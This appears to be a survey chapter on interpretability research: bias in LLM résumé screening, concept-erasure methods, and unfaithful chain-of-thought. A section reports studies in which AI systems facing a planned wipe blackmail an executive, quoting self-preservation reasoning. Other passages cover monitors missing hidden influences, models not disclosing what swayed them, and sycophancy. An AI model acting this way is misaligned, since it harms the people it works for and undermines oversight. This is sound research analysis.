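Models can infer a candidate's background without using it much. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open models de-identified résumés that listed the same languages. The models still identified the intended ethnic or cultural group about 76 per cent of the time, but they gave the groups nearly the same scores. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one group's selection rate was 0.39 times the other's. Most of this apparent bias came from forcing a choice, since most models declared a tie at least 94 per cent of the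 time when ties were allowed.

These four studies test whether the bias exists, not whether the internal edit works.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

The edit is called affine concept editing. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using a separate dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. That dataset was built from 116 short scenarios that a language model wrote about decisions such as hiring and credit. The procedure for race at one layer has four steps.

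The method first averages the activations over all tokens, giving r₊ for the white versions of the scenarios and r₋ for the Black versions. The difference between these averages is δ = r₊ − r₋.

Second, divide each coordinate of δ by that neuron's standard deviation, σ, and scale the result to a length of 1:

u = (δ/σ) / ‖δ/σ‖.

Karvonen and Marks call this whitening. It reduces the weight of neurons whose values vary widely for reasons unrelated to race.

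Third, find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).

Fourth, while the model screens résumés, shift every activation vector v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the average activation along u is 52 for white candidates and 50 for Black candidates, the researchers set every activation's component along u to 51. They make the same correction for gender, and apply both at every layer and token.

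A simpler edit would set the coordinate along u to zero. In this example, that would move the activations by about 50 units instead of about one, even though only the 2-unit difference relates to race. In early tests, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

### How one direction gathers many weak contributions

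Suppose race shifts the average value of 400 neurons by 0.2 standard deviations each, and the rest of their variation is independent. A classifier that uses only one of these neurons predicts the candidate's race correctly 54 per cent of the time. If it adds up all 400 with the right signs, the noise partly cancels, as it did when a regression added up weak proxies for race. The groups are then four standard deviations apart, and the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time.

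The difference in means includes all 400 shifts without anyone having to decide which neurons matter. An engineer who kept only the strongest neurons would discard most of the shifts. Moving activations to the midpoint along the combined direction neutralises all 400 shifts together.

This only works for shifts that are consistent on average. If a neuron's activation rises with Black names on senior résumés and falls by the same amount on junior ones, its average shift is zero, so the direction doesn't capture it.

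Karvonen and Marks also used attribution patching to rank sparse autoencoder features by their effect on the decision. Models with more race- or gender-related features near the top of the ranking seemed more biased on realistic prompts. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they treat the pattern as suggestive. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

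### Results of the edit

The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 2.5 points in all cases and less than 1 point in most. The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the interview rates are for realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
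| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to bias correction, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Raising the interview rate for white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would close a 12-point racial gap but add only 6 points to the average. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6, for a total of 12. The edit must also have made this model more lenient for some other reason. Gemma-2 27B gives the clearest evidence of bias correction, since its gap shrank while its interview rate and MMLU score hardly changed.

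The researchers also tested a cue that anonymisation might miss. They removed the usual signs of identity and added one line about membership of an alumni technology group at Howard, Morehouse, Georgetown or Emory. The first two are historically Black institutions, and the other two are predominantly white ones in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced this gap.

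The direction for race came from different scenarios and a different kind of cue, so it could not have picked up peculiarities of these résumés or universities. It also was not trained to change the model's decisions, which avoids a problem with the learned patches that Makelov and colleagues studied, where training to produce an effect can find a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The result suggests that names and universities influence the decision through something they share.

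That shared factor may not be race alone. Names signal class as well as race, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that universities also signal prestige and region. An auditor could test this with names and universities that differ in perceived class but not in race.

### What removing a bias proves

If swapping the name changes the interview rate by 10 points before an edit and by 1 point after it, the edit may have erased the directions that carry nine-tenths of the effect. It may instead have made the model less sensitive to everything in the résumé, which would also shrink the racial gap. For example, the gap would disappear if the edited model rejected every applicant.

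As a control, Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, removed 500 random dimensions from Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional activations at one layer. The model then rejected every university applicant, so its measured bias fell to zero. Without the acceptance rates, the random edit would have looked better than any edit aimed at race.

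An auditor therefore needs several controls:

- *Random directions.* Edits of the same size along directions unrelated to race should leave the racial gap in place.
- *Unrelated effects.* Adding a degree or five years of experience should change the decision about as much as before.
- *Other attributes.* Editing the race direction alone should close the racial gap but leave most of the gender gap.
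- *Re-probing.* A new probe, trained on the edited activations, should no longer be able to read race.

Karvonen and Marks report MMLU scores and interview rates, which rule out a general collapse of the model, but they don't report results for random directions or new probes. Changing a single random direction among thousands would probably have little effect, so a direction for another concept that varies as much between résumés would be a more demanding comparison.

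Even if the edit passed all these tests, the auditor would still need to show that the directions can reproduce the effect before claiming to have located it. To test this, the auditor could copy only the coordinate along u from the Black version of a résumé into the white version and check whether the original gap appears. Because the edit covers every layer and token, its success also wouldn't show where in the network the model uses race.

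### Recovering a concept after erasure

Erasing one direction can leave a concept easy to detect. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed vector of numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed it from words that should be neutral. Afterward, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words stereotyped as female, such as "receptionist" and "caregiver".

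Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender before the edit and sorted them into two clusters by their edited vectors. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 such words and tested on 4,000 others, predicted the original lean with 88.9 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 96.5 per cent with a second debiasing method, which was meant to confine gender to one coordinate during training. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

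#### Iterative nullspace projection

One response is to keep removing directions until a linear probe fails. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called this iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, with weights w, and remove the part of each vector that the classifier uses:

x → x − (w·x / ‖w‖²)w.

Then they train another classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat.

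After 35 rounds of removing learned directions, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning words from female-leaning ones fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "mother" and "father" lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. A small neural network could still recover gender 85 per cent of the time, because the method only guards against linear classifiers.

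The number of rounds needed to remove gender partly reflects the method, so an auditor can't use it to infer how widely a model spreads the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection along the difference between the group means, and it disturbed other relationships between words less.

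#### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one direction can be enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, including the standard ones for training classifiers, if and only if the groups have the same mean activations. A linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every example sat at its group's mean. If the means are equal, the classifier would make the same prediction for all of those examples, so it can't beat a constant guess.

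Nullspace projection needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference in means, so removing the weights' direction leaves part of that difference behind.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two groups, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

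where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how far x lies towards one group, allowing for noise and correlations between neurons. LEACE then subtracts that multiple of δ, the raw difference in means.

Karvonen and Marks's formula doesn't guarantee equal group means, because it subtracts along the rescaled direction u. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons each differ by 1 between the groups, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The direction u gives the first neuron twice the weight of the second, so the edit removes 1.2 from the first difference and 0.6 from the second, leaving −0.2 and 0.4. With normally distributed noise, the best linear probe would identify the group correctly 55 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent before the edit. LEACE would reduce both differences to zero.

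The order of the edits also matters, because editing an early layer changes the activations in all later ones. Belrose and colleagues warn that directions calculated from the unedited model may then fail to erase the concept, so they edit one layer and recalculate the next layer's activations before choosing its edit.

They used this procedure to test how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The original LLaMA 7B had a prediction error of 0.69 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, while erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older method, which also removed all the linear information but ignored correlations between activations, raised it to 3.24. The random control shows that the model relies on part-of-speech information, and the gap between the two erasure methods shows that damage to other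 information can greatly exaggerate how much.

#### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same mean score and still be distinguishable. Suppose every member of group A scores 0, while three-quarters of group B score −1 and the rest score 3. Both groups average 0, but a random member of A outscores a random member of B 75 per cent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. A screening model that selects everyone above a cut-off for interview could treat these groups very differently.

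Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can also leave it readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. In hiring, race could shift the activations one way for strong candidates and the other way for weak ones, so that the overall mean activations are the same for each race. An auditor can remove the remaining information by erasing race separately within each group of similarly qualified candidates.

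Even if a nonlinear probe could still detect race in the model's representations after Karvonen and Marks's edit, the small remaining gap would show that the model made little use of it on these résumés. Further training could increase that use. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a model's representations of short biographies, the gap between men and women in a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the edited representations. A company that fine-tunes its screening model after an edit would therefore have to repeat the audit.

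### Whether the directions transfer

Karvonen and Marks's directions worked on prompts very different from those used to find them. Nguyen and Tan had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They asked the models to make university admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. They then trained a subspace so that replacing one applicant's activations within it with another's would have the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. The best subspace had 500 dimensions for Gemma and 1,000 for LLaMA. To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's activations within the subspace with the average over all races.

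The bias score compares the decisions for Asian, Black, Latino and white applicants with the same qualifications. It runs from 0, when race never changes the decision, to 50, when two of the four applicants with each set of qualifications are accepted and two are rejected. The table shows the results of applying the subspace from Gemma's admissions task in other settings. A control experiment averaged the model's entire state at the same layer.

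| Setting | Original bias score | After averaging race subspace | After averaging whole state | Change in acceptance rate from race averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 11.9 | +5 points |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 20.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 15.2 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | +21 points |

The subspace transferred well to hiring, but the lower bias score with a bulleted profile is misleading because the acceptance rate fell from 41 to 4 per cent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole state reduced the bias almost as much as intervening on the subspace, so there is little evidence that the subspace isolated race. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

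Several differences between the studies could explain why Karvonen and Marks did better. Their models were larger, they edited every layer instead of one, and they computed their directions from mean differences instead of training them on decisions. A large trained subspace has more room to fit details of one prompt format. Nguyen and Tan chose 500 dimensions because that size removed bias best, so the number doesn't show that Gemma represents race across 500 directions. Applying the mean-difference edit to Gemma 2B, with the same lists and free-text profiles, would help separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

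## Hints that bias a model's written reasoning

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning models wrote before judging résumés, even where the candidate's apparent identity changed the decision. The reasoning may still have carried the bias, because a name could make a model slightly more likely to write sentences that help one candidate without mentioning race. The features would then be sentences, and the effect may be spread across dozens of them.

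Models often leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion from the user. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These rates also depend on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

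A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt produces different reasoning each time. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to measure how individual sentences affect the answer. They keep a piece of reasoning up to a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and count how often each answer appears.

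### Moving reasoning into a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU, with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the model gave the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

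They then applied a method called transplant resampling:

1. Cut the reasoning after sentence i.
2. Move sentences 1 to i into a prompt with the same question but no hint.
3. Let the model finish from there 100 times, and record the share pᵢ that give the suggested answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence.

The new prompt doesn't contain the hint, so the hint can affect the answer only through the transplanted sentences. The method is a form of patching that copies text instead of activations between runs.

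The share giving the suggested answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues describe the hint's influence as subtle, diffuse and cumulative. It is subtle because the model doesn't immediately correct the biased reasoning when it continues from it without the hint. In what they call "nudged reasoning", the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check a step. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often marks such a check, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

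With 100 samples, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring cuts is about 7. The method therefore can't measure the effect of a sentence that adds 2 points, but it easily detects a rise of 50 points over the whole text. The changes between cuts add up exactly to the total rise, which isn't true when an engineer removes features one at a time. However, each sentence gets credit only for what it adds to the sentences before it, so a sentence that repeats an earlier point may have a measured effect of zero.

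### How much of the rise comes from the hint

All 40 pieces of reasoning ended in the suggested answer, and this selection would make the curves rise even without a hint. Suppose the model answers B 20 per cent of the time when it sees no hint. If a researcher applies the same procedure to a run that ended in B, the share answering B starts at 20 per cent and ends close to 100.

When a model writes its own next sentence, the expected change in pᵢ is zero, because pᵢ₋₁ already averages over everything the model might write next. pᵢ rises in runs that end in B and falls in the others, while the average stays at 20 per cent. To isolate the hint's effect, a researcher could transplant a random sample of hinted reasoning, whatever answer it reached. If the hint raises the share of B from 20 to 40 per cent and acts entirely through the reasoning, the average curve should rise from 20 to 40. The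 researcher could also compare the selected curves with those of unhinted reasoning that reached the same answer.

The 40 curves therefore show that reasoning can lead the model to a suggested answer without mentioning the hint, but not how much of the hint's effect happens this way. The drop in how often "Wait" appears is better evidence that hints change how the model reasons, because it comes from comparing reasoning written with and without a hint. But it doesn't show how much the missing checks affect the answer.

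Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used transplant resampling on the same model. They added a misleading cue to each question, either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option (an evidence cue) or an assertion without evidence that the option was correct (an answer cue). The model chose the wrong option 73 per cent of the time with an answer cue, 63 per cent with an evidence cue, and 12 per cent with neither.

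For each cue, the researchers took 20 "silent" traces (reasoning that never mentions the cue) that reached the wrong option. They cut each trace every four sentences and resampled 30 times. In a mirror test, they took 40 other silent traces in which the model had resisted the cue and moved this reasoning into a prompt that contained the cue. Positions in the table run from 0 at the start of a trace to 1 at the end, and all figures are medians.

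| | Evidence cue | Answer cue |
|---|---|---|
| Position where the wrong option reaches one half | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Average share of the wrong option along the trace | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Mirror test: position where it falls to one half | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that fabricated evidence shapes the reasoning early, while an assertion acts closer to the conclusion. They note that they have no matched clean traces, so the late rise after an assertion may just be how the model ordinarily commits to an answer. If clean traces also reached one half at about 0.72, the timing would not be evidence that the assertion had affected the earlier reasoning.

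The difference between the cues is harder to explain by selection, since all 40 traces in the main test ended in the wrong option. It may partly reflect how the researchers defined silence. They counted a trace as silent if it never restated the fabricated claim, even if it reasoned from that claim. Some evidence traces counted as silent may therefore have used the false claim in their opening sentences.

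Monitors also have trouble detecting a cue's influence when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model read the reasoning and rate how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. When the monitored model's reasoning mentioned the cue, the monitor ranked a corrupted decision above a clean one 78 per cent of the time. When the reasoning didn't mention the cue, this fell to 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

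### Effects that bypass the reasoning

The hint stays in the prompt while the model reasons, so it can affect the final answer directly as well as through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate these two effects by treating the whole reasoning as a mediator. To measure the direct effect on the probability of the hinted answer, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the prompt but use the reasoning written with it.

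The experiments covered three small models and three sets of questions. With a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was significant in all nine combinations, even though a judge model had found no mention of the hint in the reasoning. The direct effect was often about as large. It was usually larger than the indirect effect when the prompt's metadata stated the answer, and smaller when black squares marked the answer. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

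The judge model detected only 31 per cent of the hand-labelled mentions of the hint, so some of the reasoning counted as not mentioning it probably did.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected the answer. If so, repeated sampling should sometimes produce a mention of the hint. They tested this on runs that gave the hinted answer. In 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90 per cent of the time, while the two Llama models did so less than 50 per cent of the time. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints in these small models. An auditor can expose some hidden influences by reading many samples instead of one, but this won't work for every kind of hint.

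### Sentences that favour one candidate

Macar and colleagues also studied résumé screening, using Qwen3-8B and the prompts from Karvonen and Marks. They chose eight résumés on which the decision varied from run to run, with an average yes rate of 46.3 per cent. For each résumé and each of four names, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into clusters, ignoring names and pronouns, and calculated the effect of each cluster C:

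Effect(C) = the average, over sentences sᵢ in C, of p(yes | sentences 1 to i) − p(yes | sentences 1 to i − 1).

Each resample gives only a yes or a no, so the method depends on pooling results across sentences. When half the results are yes, a cluster needs about 5,000 sentences to bring the standard error down to 1 percentage point.

The table gives examples from several résumés, with names and pronouns standardised. The last column compares how often each sentence appeared for a Black woman and for a white man, assuming the researchers reported natural logarithms.

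| Typical sentence | Change in yes rate (points) | Frequency, Black woman relative to white man |
|---|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +7.5 | 1.21 |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets." | +3.6 | 1.10 |
| "He's a Managing Member and CTO." | −3.4 | 0.89 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 | 1.28 |

Each cluster can account for only a small part of the gap between candidates. If the sentence in the first row appears in 40 per cent of the reasoning about one candidate and 33 per cent about the other, it adds about half a point to the gap. The sentence about languages narrows the gap, because it lowers the yes rate and appears more often for the Black woman.

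These effects are relative to what the model would otherwise have written at that point. Sentences describing a candidate as too senior generally lowered the yes rate, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four of the eight résumés, possibly because the model had already mentioned the problem and this wording was milder than the likely alternatives. "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a rejection 99 per cent of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier text has already determined the decision.

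Clusters of sentences that appeared more often for the Black woman than for the white man tended to have a more favourable effect on the decision (r = 0.25, p = 0.004), which fits the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found. But the correlation is weak, accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in effect between clusters.

### Why the mediated share is only a correlation

Macar and colleagues estimated how much of the demographic effect passes through the reasoning. For each résumé, they fitted a regression that predicted the decision from the candidate's identity and 16 variables, each recording whether a sentence from one cluster appeared. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the total effect of identity. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

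The researchers chose the names, so the total effect is causal, but they didn't choose which sentences appeared. The regression only compares reasoning that contains a sentence with reasoning that doesn't. Suppose every approval ends with "So yes, interview them", and no rejection does. Adding this sentence to the regression would reduce the coefficient on identity to zero and give an estimated mediation of 100 per cent, even if the name affected the decision directly and the model added the sentence afterwards.

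Resampling avoids this problem by holding the earlier text fixed and comparing a sentence with alternatives the model might write. Macar and colleagues note that their mediation estimate doesn't use resampling, and they present it as a measure of how much the sentences can explain overall. Averaging percentages is also a problem when some total effects are small. If identity changes the yes rate by 2 points and the estimated direct effect is −1 point, the mediated share is 150 per cent.

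For a causal estimate, an auditor could move the reasoning the model wrote about one candidate into the other candidate's prompt, change the names and pronouns to match, and let the model answer. This would give the indirect effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured, with the candidate's name in place of the hint.

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Even when a model states a motive, that motive may not have influenced its decision. In a scenario that Macar and colleagues adapted from Lynch and colleagues, an AI system reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

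For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 runs that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. They sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The counterfactual importance of a sentence is

D(P‖Q) = the sum, over outcomes a, of P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)],

where Q is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence in place and P is the distribution when the model writes something with a different meaning instead. The result, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical.

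When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may express the same idea later, which hides the effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence onwards and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there, and they count the rounds until no similar sentence appears. A stricter measure of a sentence's importance, counterfactual++, uses only runs in which the idea never returns.

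Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, scored higher.

Plans score high partly because of the method. Runs in which no similar plan ever appears have probably gone in another direction, so they would contain less blackmail even if the removed sentence had made no difference. The low scores for self-preservation sentences are more convincing, because selecting runs without such sentences should, if anything, exaggerate their importance. Those runs may be ones in which the model accepts the shutdown.

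Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning, which barely changed the blackmail rate. The test included sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, which matters because handwritten text often has little effect. When they inserted other thoughts to discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns, handwritten sentences barely changed the outcome, but sentences with similar meanings obtained by resampling sometimes eliminated blackmail.

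### Whether small effects can rule out a motive

Even an importance of 0.001 to 0.003 can matter, because the measure grows with the square of the change. If there were only two outcomes and half the runs ended in blackmail, D would be about 2Δ², where Δ is the change in the blackmail rate. An importance of 0.001 to 0.003 would then mean a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Ten sentences that each raised the rate by 3 points could together raise it by 30. The group's importance would be roughly 0.19, a hundred times that of each sentence.

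Counterfactual++ guards against some of this accumulation by excluding runs in which the removed sentence's idea comes back. But it keeps everything before that sentence, including earlier statements of the motive. It may also miss the motive when it is worded differently, such as "Must prevent wipe at all costs" instead of "My primary goal is survival."

The motive may also appear in sentences that the researchers put in another category. For example, they classify a threat to expose the executive "unless he cancels the wipe" as a plan. The threat already serves self-preservation, so the model may not need to state that goal separately. The experiments give good evidence that *stating* the motive has little effect, but they don't rule out the influence of a motive spread across the plan and the rest of the reasoning.

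Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say that it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role, since the text may not match the model's internal representations. They still consider it informative, because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. Their account of nudged reasoning makes this caution more important. They note that if hidden information can skew a whole text, a monitor may not find a single "lie" in it.

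A more direct test would change the emails so that the system no longer faces a wipe, and compare the blackmail rates. This would measure the total effect of the threat, however many sentences conveyed it. The new emails would have to keep the executive's affair and the conflict over company strategy, so that only the threat changed.

### Whether models can report the influence themselves

Asking the model what influenced it would take much less computation than resampling. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had eleven frontier models answer questions that came with a user's suggestion. Each model had to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on. To check these reports, the researchers removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers.

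A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion, but in at most one of four new answers without it. It counted as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer at least three times out of four without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

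| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Nine of the eleven frontier models disclosed only 1 to 31 per cent of the influential suggestions. The last row shows the result of a training method called CREDIT. Zhou and colleagues corrected the final line of a model's own answers to match the removal test, then trained the model on the corrected versions. On a smaller test set, this raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 for the reasoning, but left the final line at 0.50.

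The researchers then examined 50 cases in which the trained Qwen3-8B wrongly credited outside information. In 48 of them, it would have given the same answer without that information. This is nearly true by definition, since a false report is one that credits information that had no influence. It is more useful to compare how often the model falsely credited non-influential information, which was 19 per cent of the cases where its answer agreed with the information but only 0.4 per cent of the others. Its false reports therefore mostly reflected agreement with the information, not dependence on it.

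Some of these reports may have been partly right. If a suggestion raises the probability of an answer from 70 to 95 per cent, at least three of four samples will still give that answer about 65 per cent of the time without the suggestion, so the test will usually label the suggestion non-influential. False reports were more common when the model was less certain, at 40 per cent when three of the four samples gave the same answer and 16 per cent when all four did. Zhou and colleagues stress that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer. A test with this threshold is poorly suited to detecting influences that each shift the probability slightly.

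Models can report some influences that are spread over several factors. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices that followed random weights for five attributes, such as the size and ceiling height of a flat. The training data never stated the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily each attribute weighed in their choices. The models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

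Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, even for kinds of choice not covered in that training. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also compares the attributes that models name with those that best predict their choices, and concludes that the underlying tendency is "only partially accessible to explicit report". In the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, however, the options showed all five attributes, so the models never had to identify an influence missing from the question.

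## Sycophancy and refusal traced through one model

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy, through agreement, praise or a convenient change of view. A model that adopts a professor's wrong suggestion, as in the experiments with hints, is being sycophantic. Sycophancy can enter an answer through many small choices of wording, so it plausibly depends on many weak features. Refusal, in which a model turns down a harmful request, looks more concentrated. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compares the two in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

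Steering along a single direction strongly changes both sycophancy and refusal. The researchers asked whether the model also relies on that direction without steering. The direction accounted for almost all of the effect they tested on refusal, but for less than a third of the effect that changing the prompt's instructions had on sycophancy.

### Noising and denoising

Patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. The "clean" run shows the behaviour, and the "corrupted" run lacks it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Noising copies corrupted states into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether the replaced states are necessary. Denoising copies clean states into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, which tests whether the copied states are sufficient.

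Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a model refuses only if one component detects a dangerous topic and another detects a request for instructions. Noising either component stops the refusal, so both look necessary. Denoising just one doesn't restore the refusal, because the other is still corrupted. If the components are redundant, so that either is enough to cause the refusal, denoising one restores it but noising one has no effect.

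The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt finds the parts that handle the language.

### Scoring edges and circuits

Researchers look for a circuit by treating the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge connects two nodes if the second reads the output of the first. Each node adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later nodes read, so nearly every node has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and the part of Qwen2.5-7B that feeds into the refusal direction at layer 15 has 260,956.

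Testing that many edges one at a time would take too long. Attribution patching estimates an edge's effect from a gradient, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the gradient at the clean value is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, even though corrupting the activation lowers the output by 1.

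Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over K points on the path between the corrupted and clean inputs:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/K) × the sum, over the K points, of ∂M/∂zᵥ.

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of node u in the clean and corrupted runs, zᵥ is the input to node v, and M measures the behaviour. In the example, the gradient is 1 along half the path, so the score is −2 × ½ = −1, which is the correct change.

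The scores only rank the edges, so the researchers still have to test the chosen circuit as a whole. For a circuit C, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu define faithfulness F and necessity N as

F(C) = [M(C only) − M(corrupted)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)]

N(C) = [M(clean) − M(C removed)] / [M(clean) − M(corrupted)].

In the "C only" run, the edges in C keep their clean values and all others take corrupted ones. The "C removed" run does the reverse. The study follows Hanna and colleagues in calling a circuit faithful if F is at least 85 per cent.

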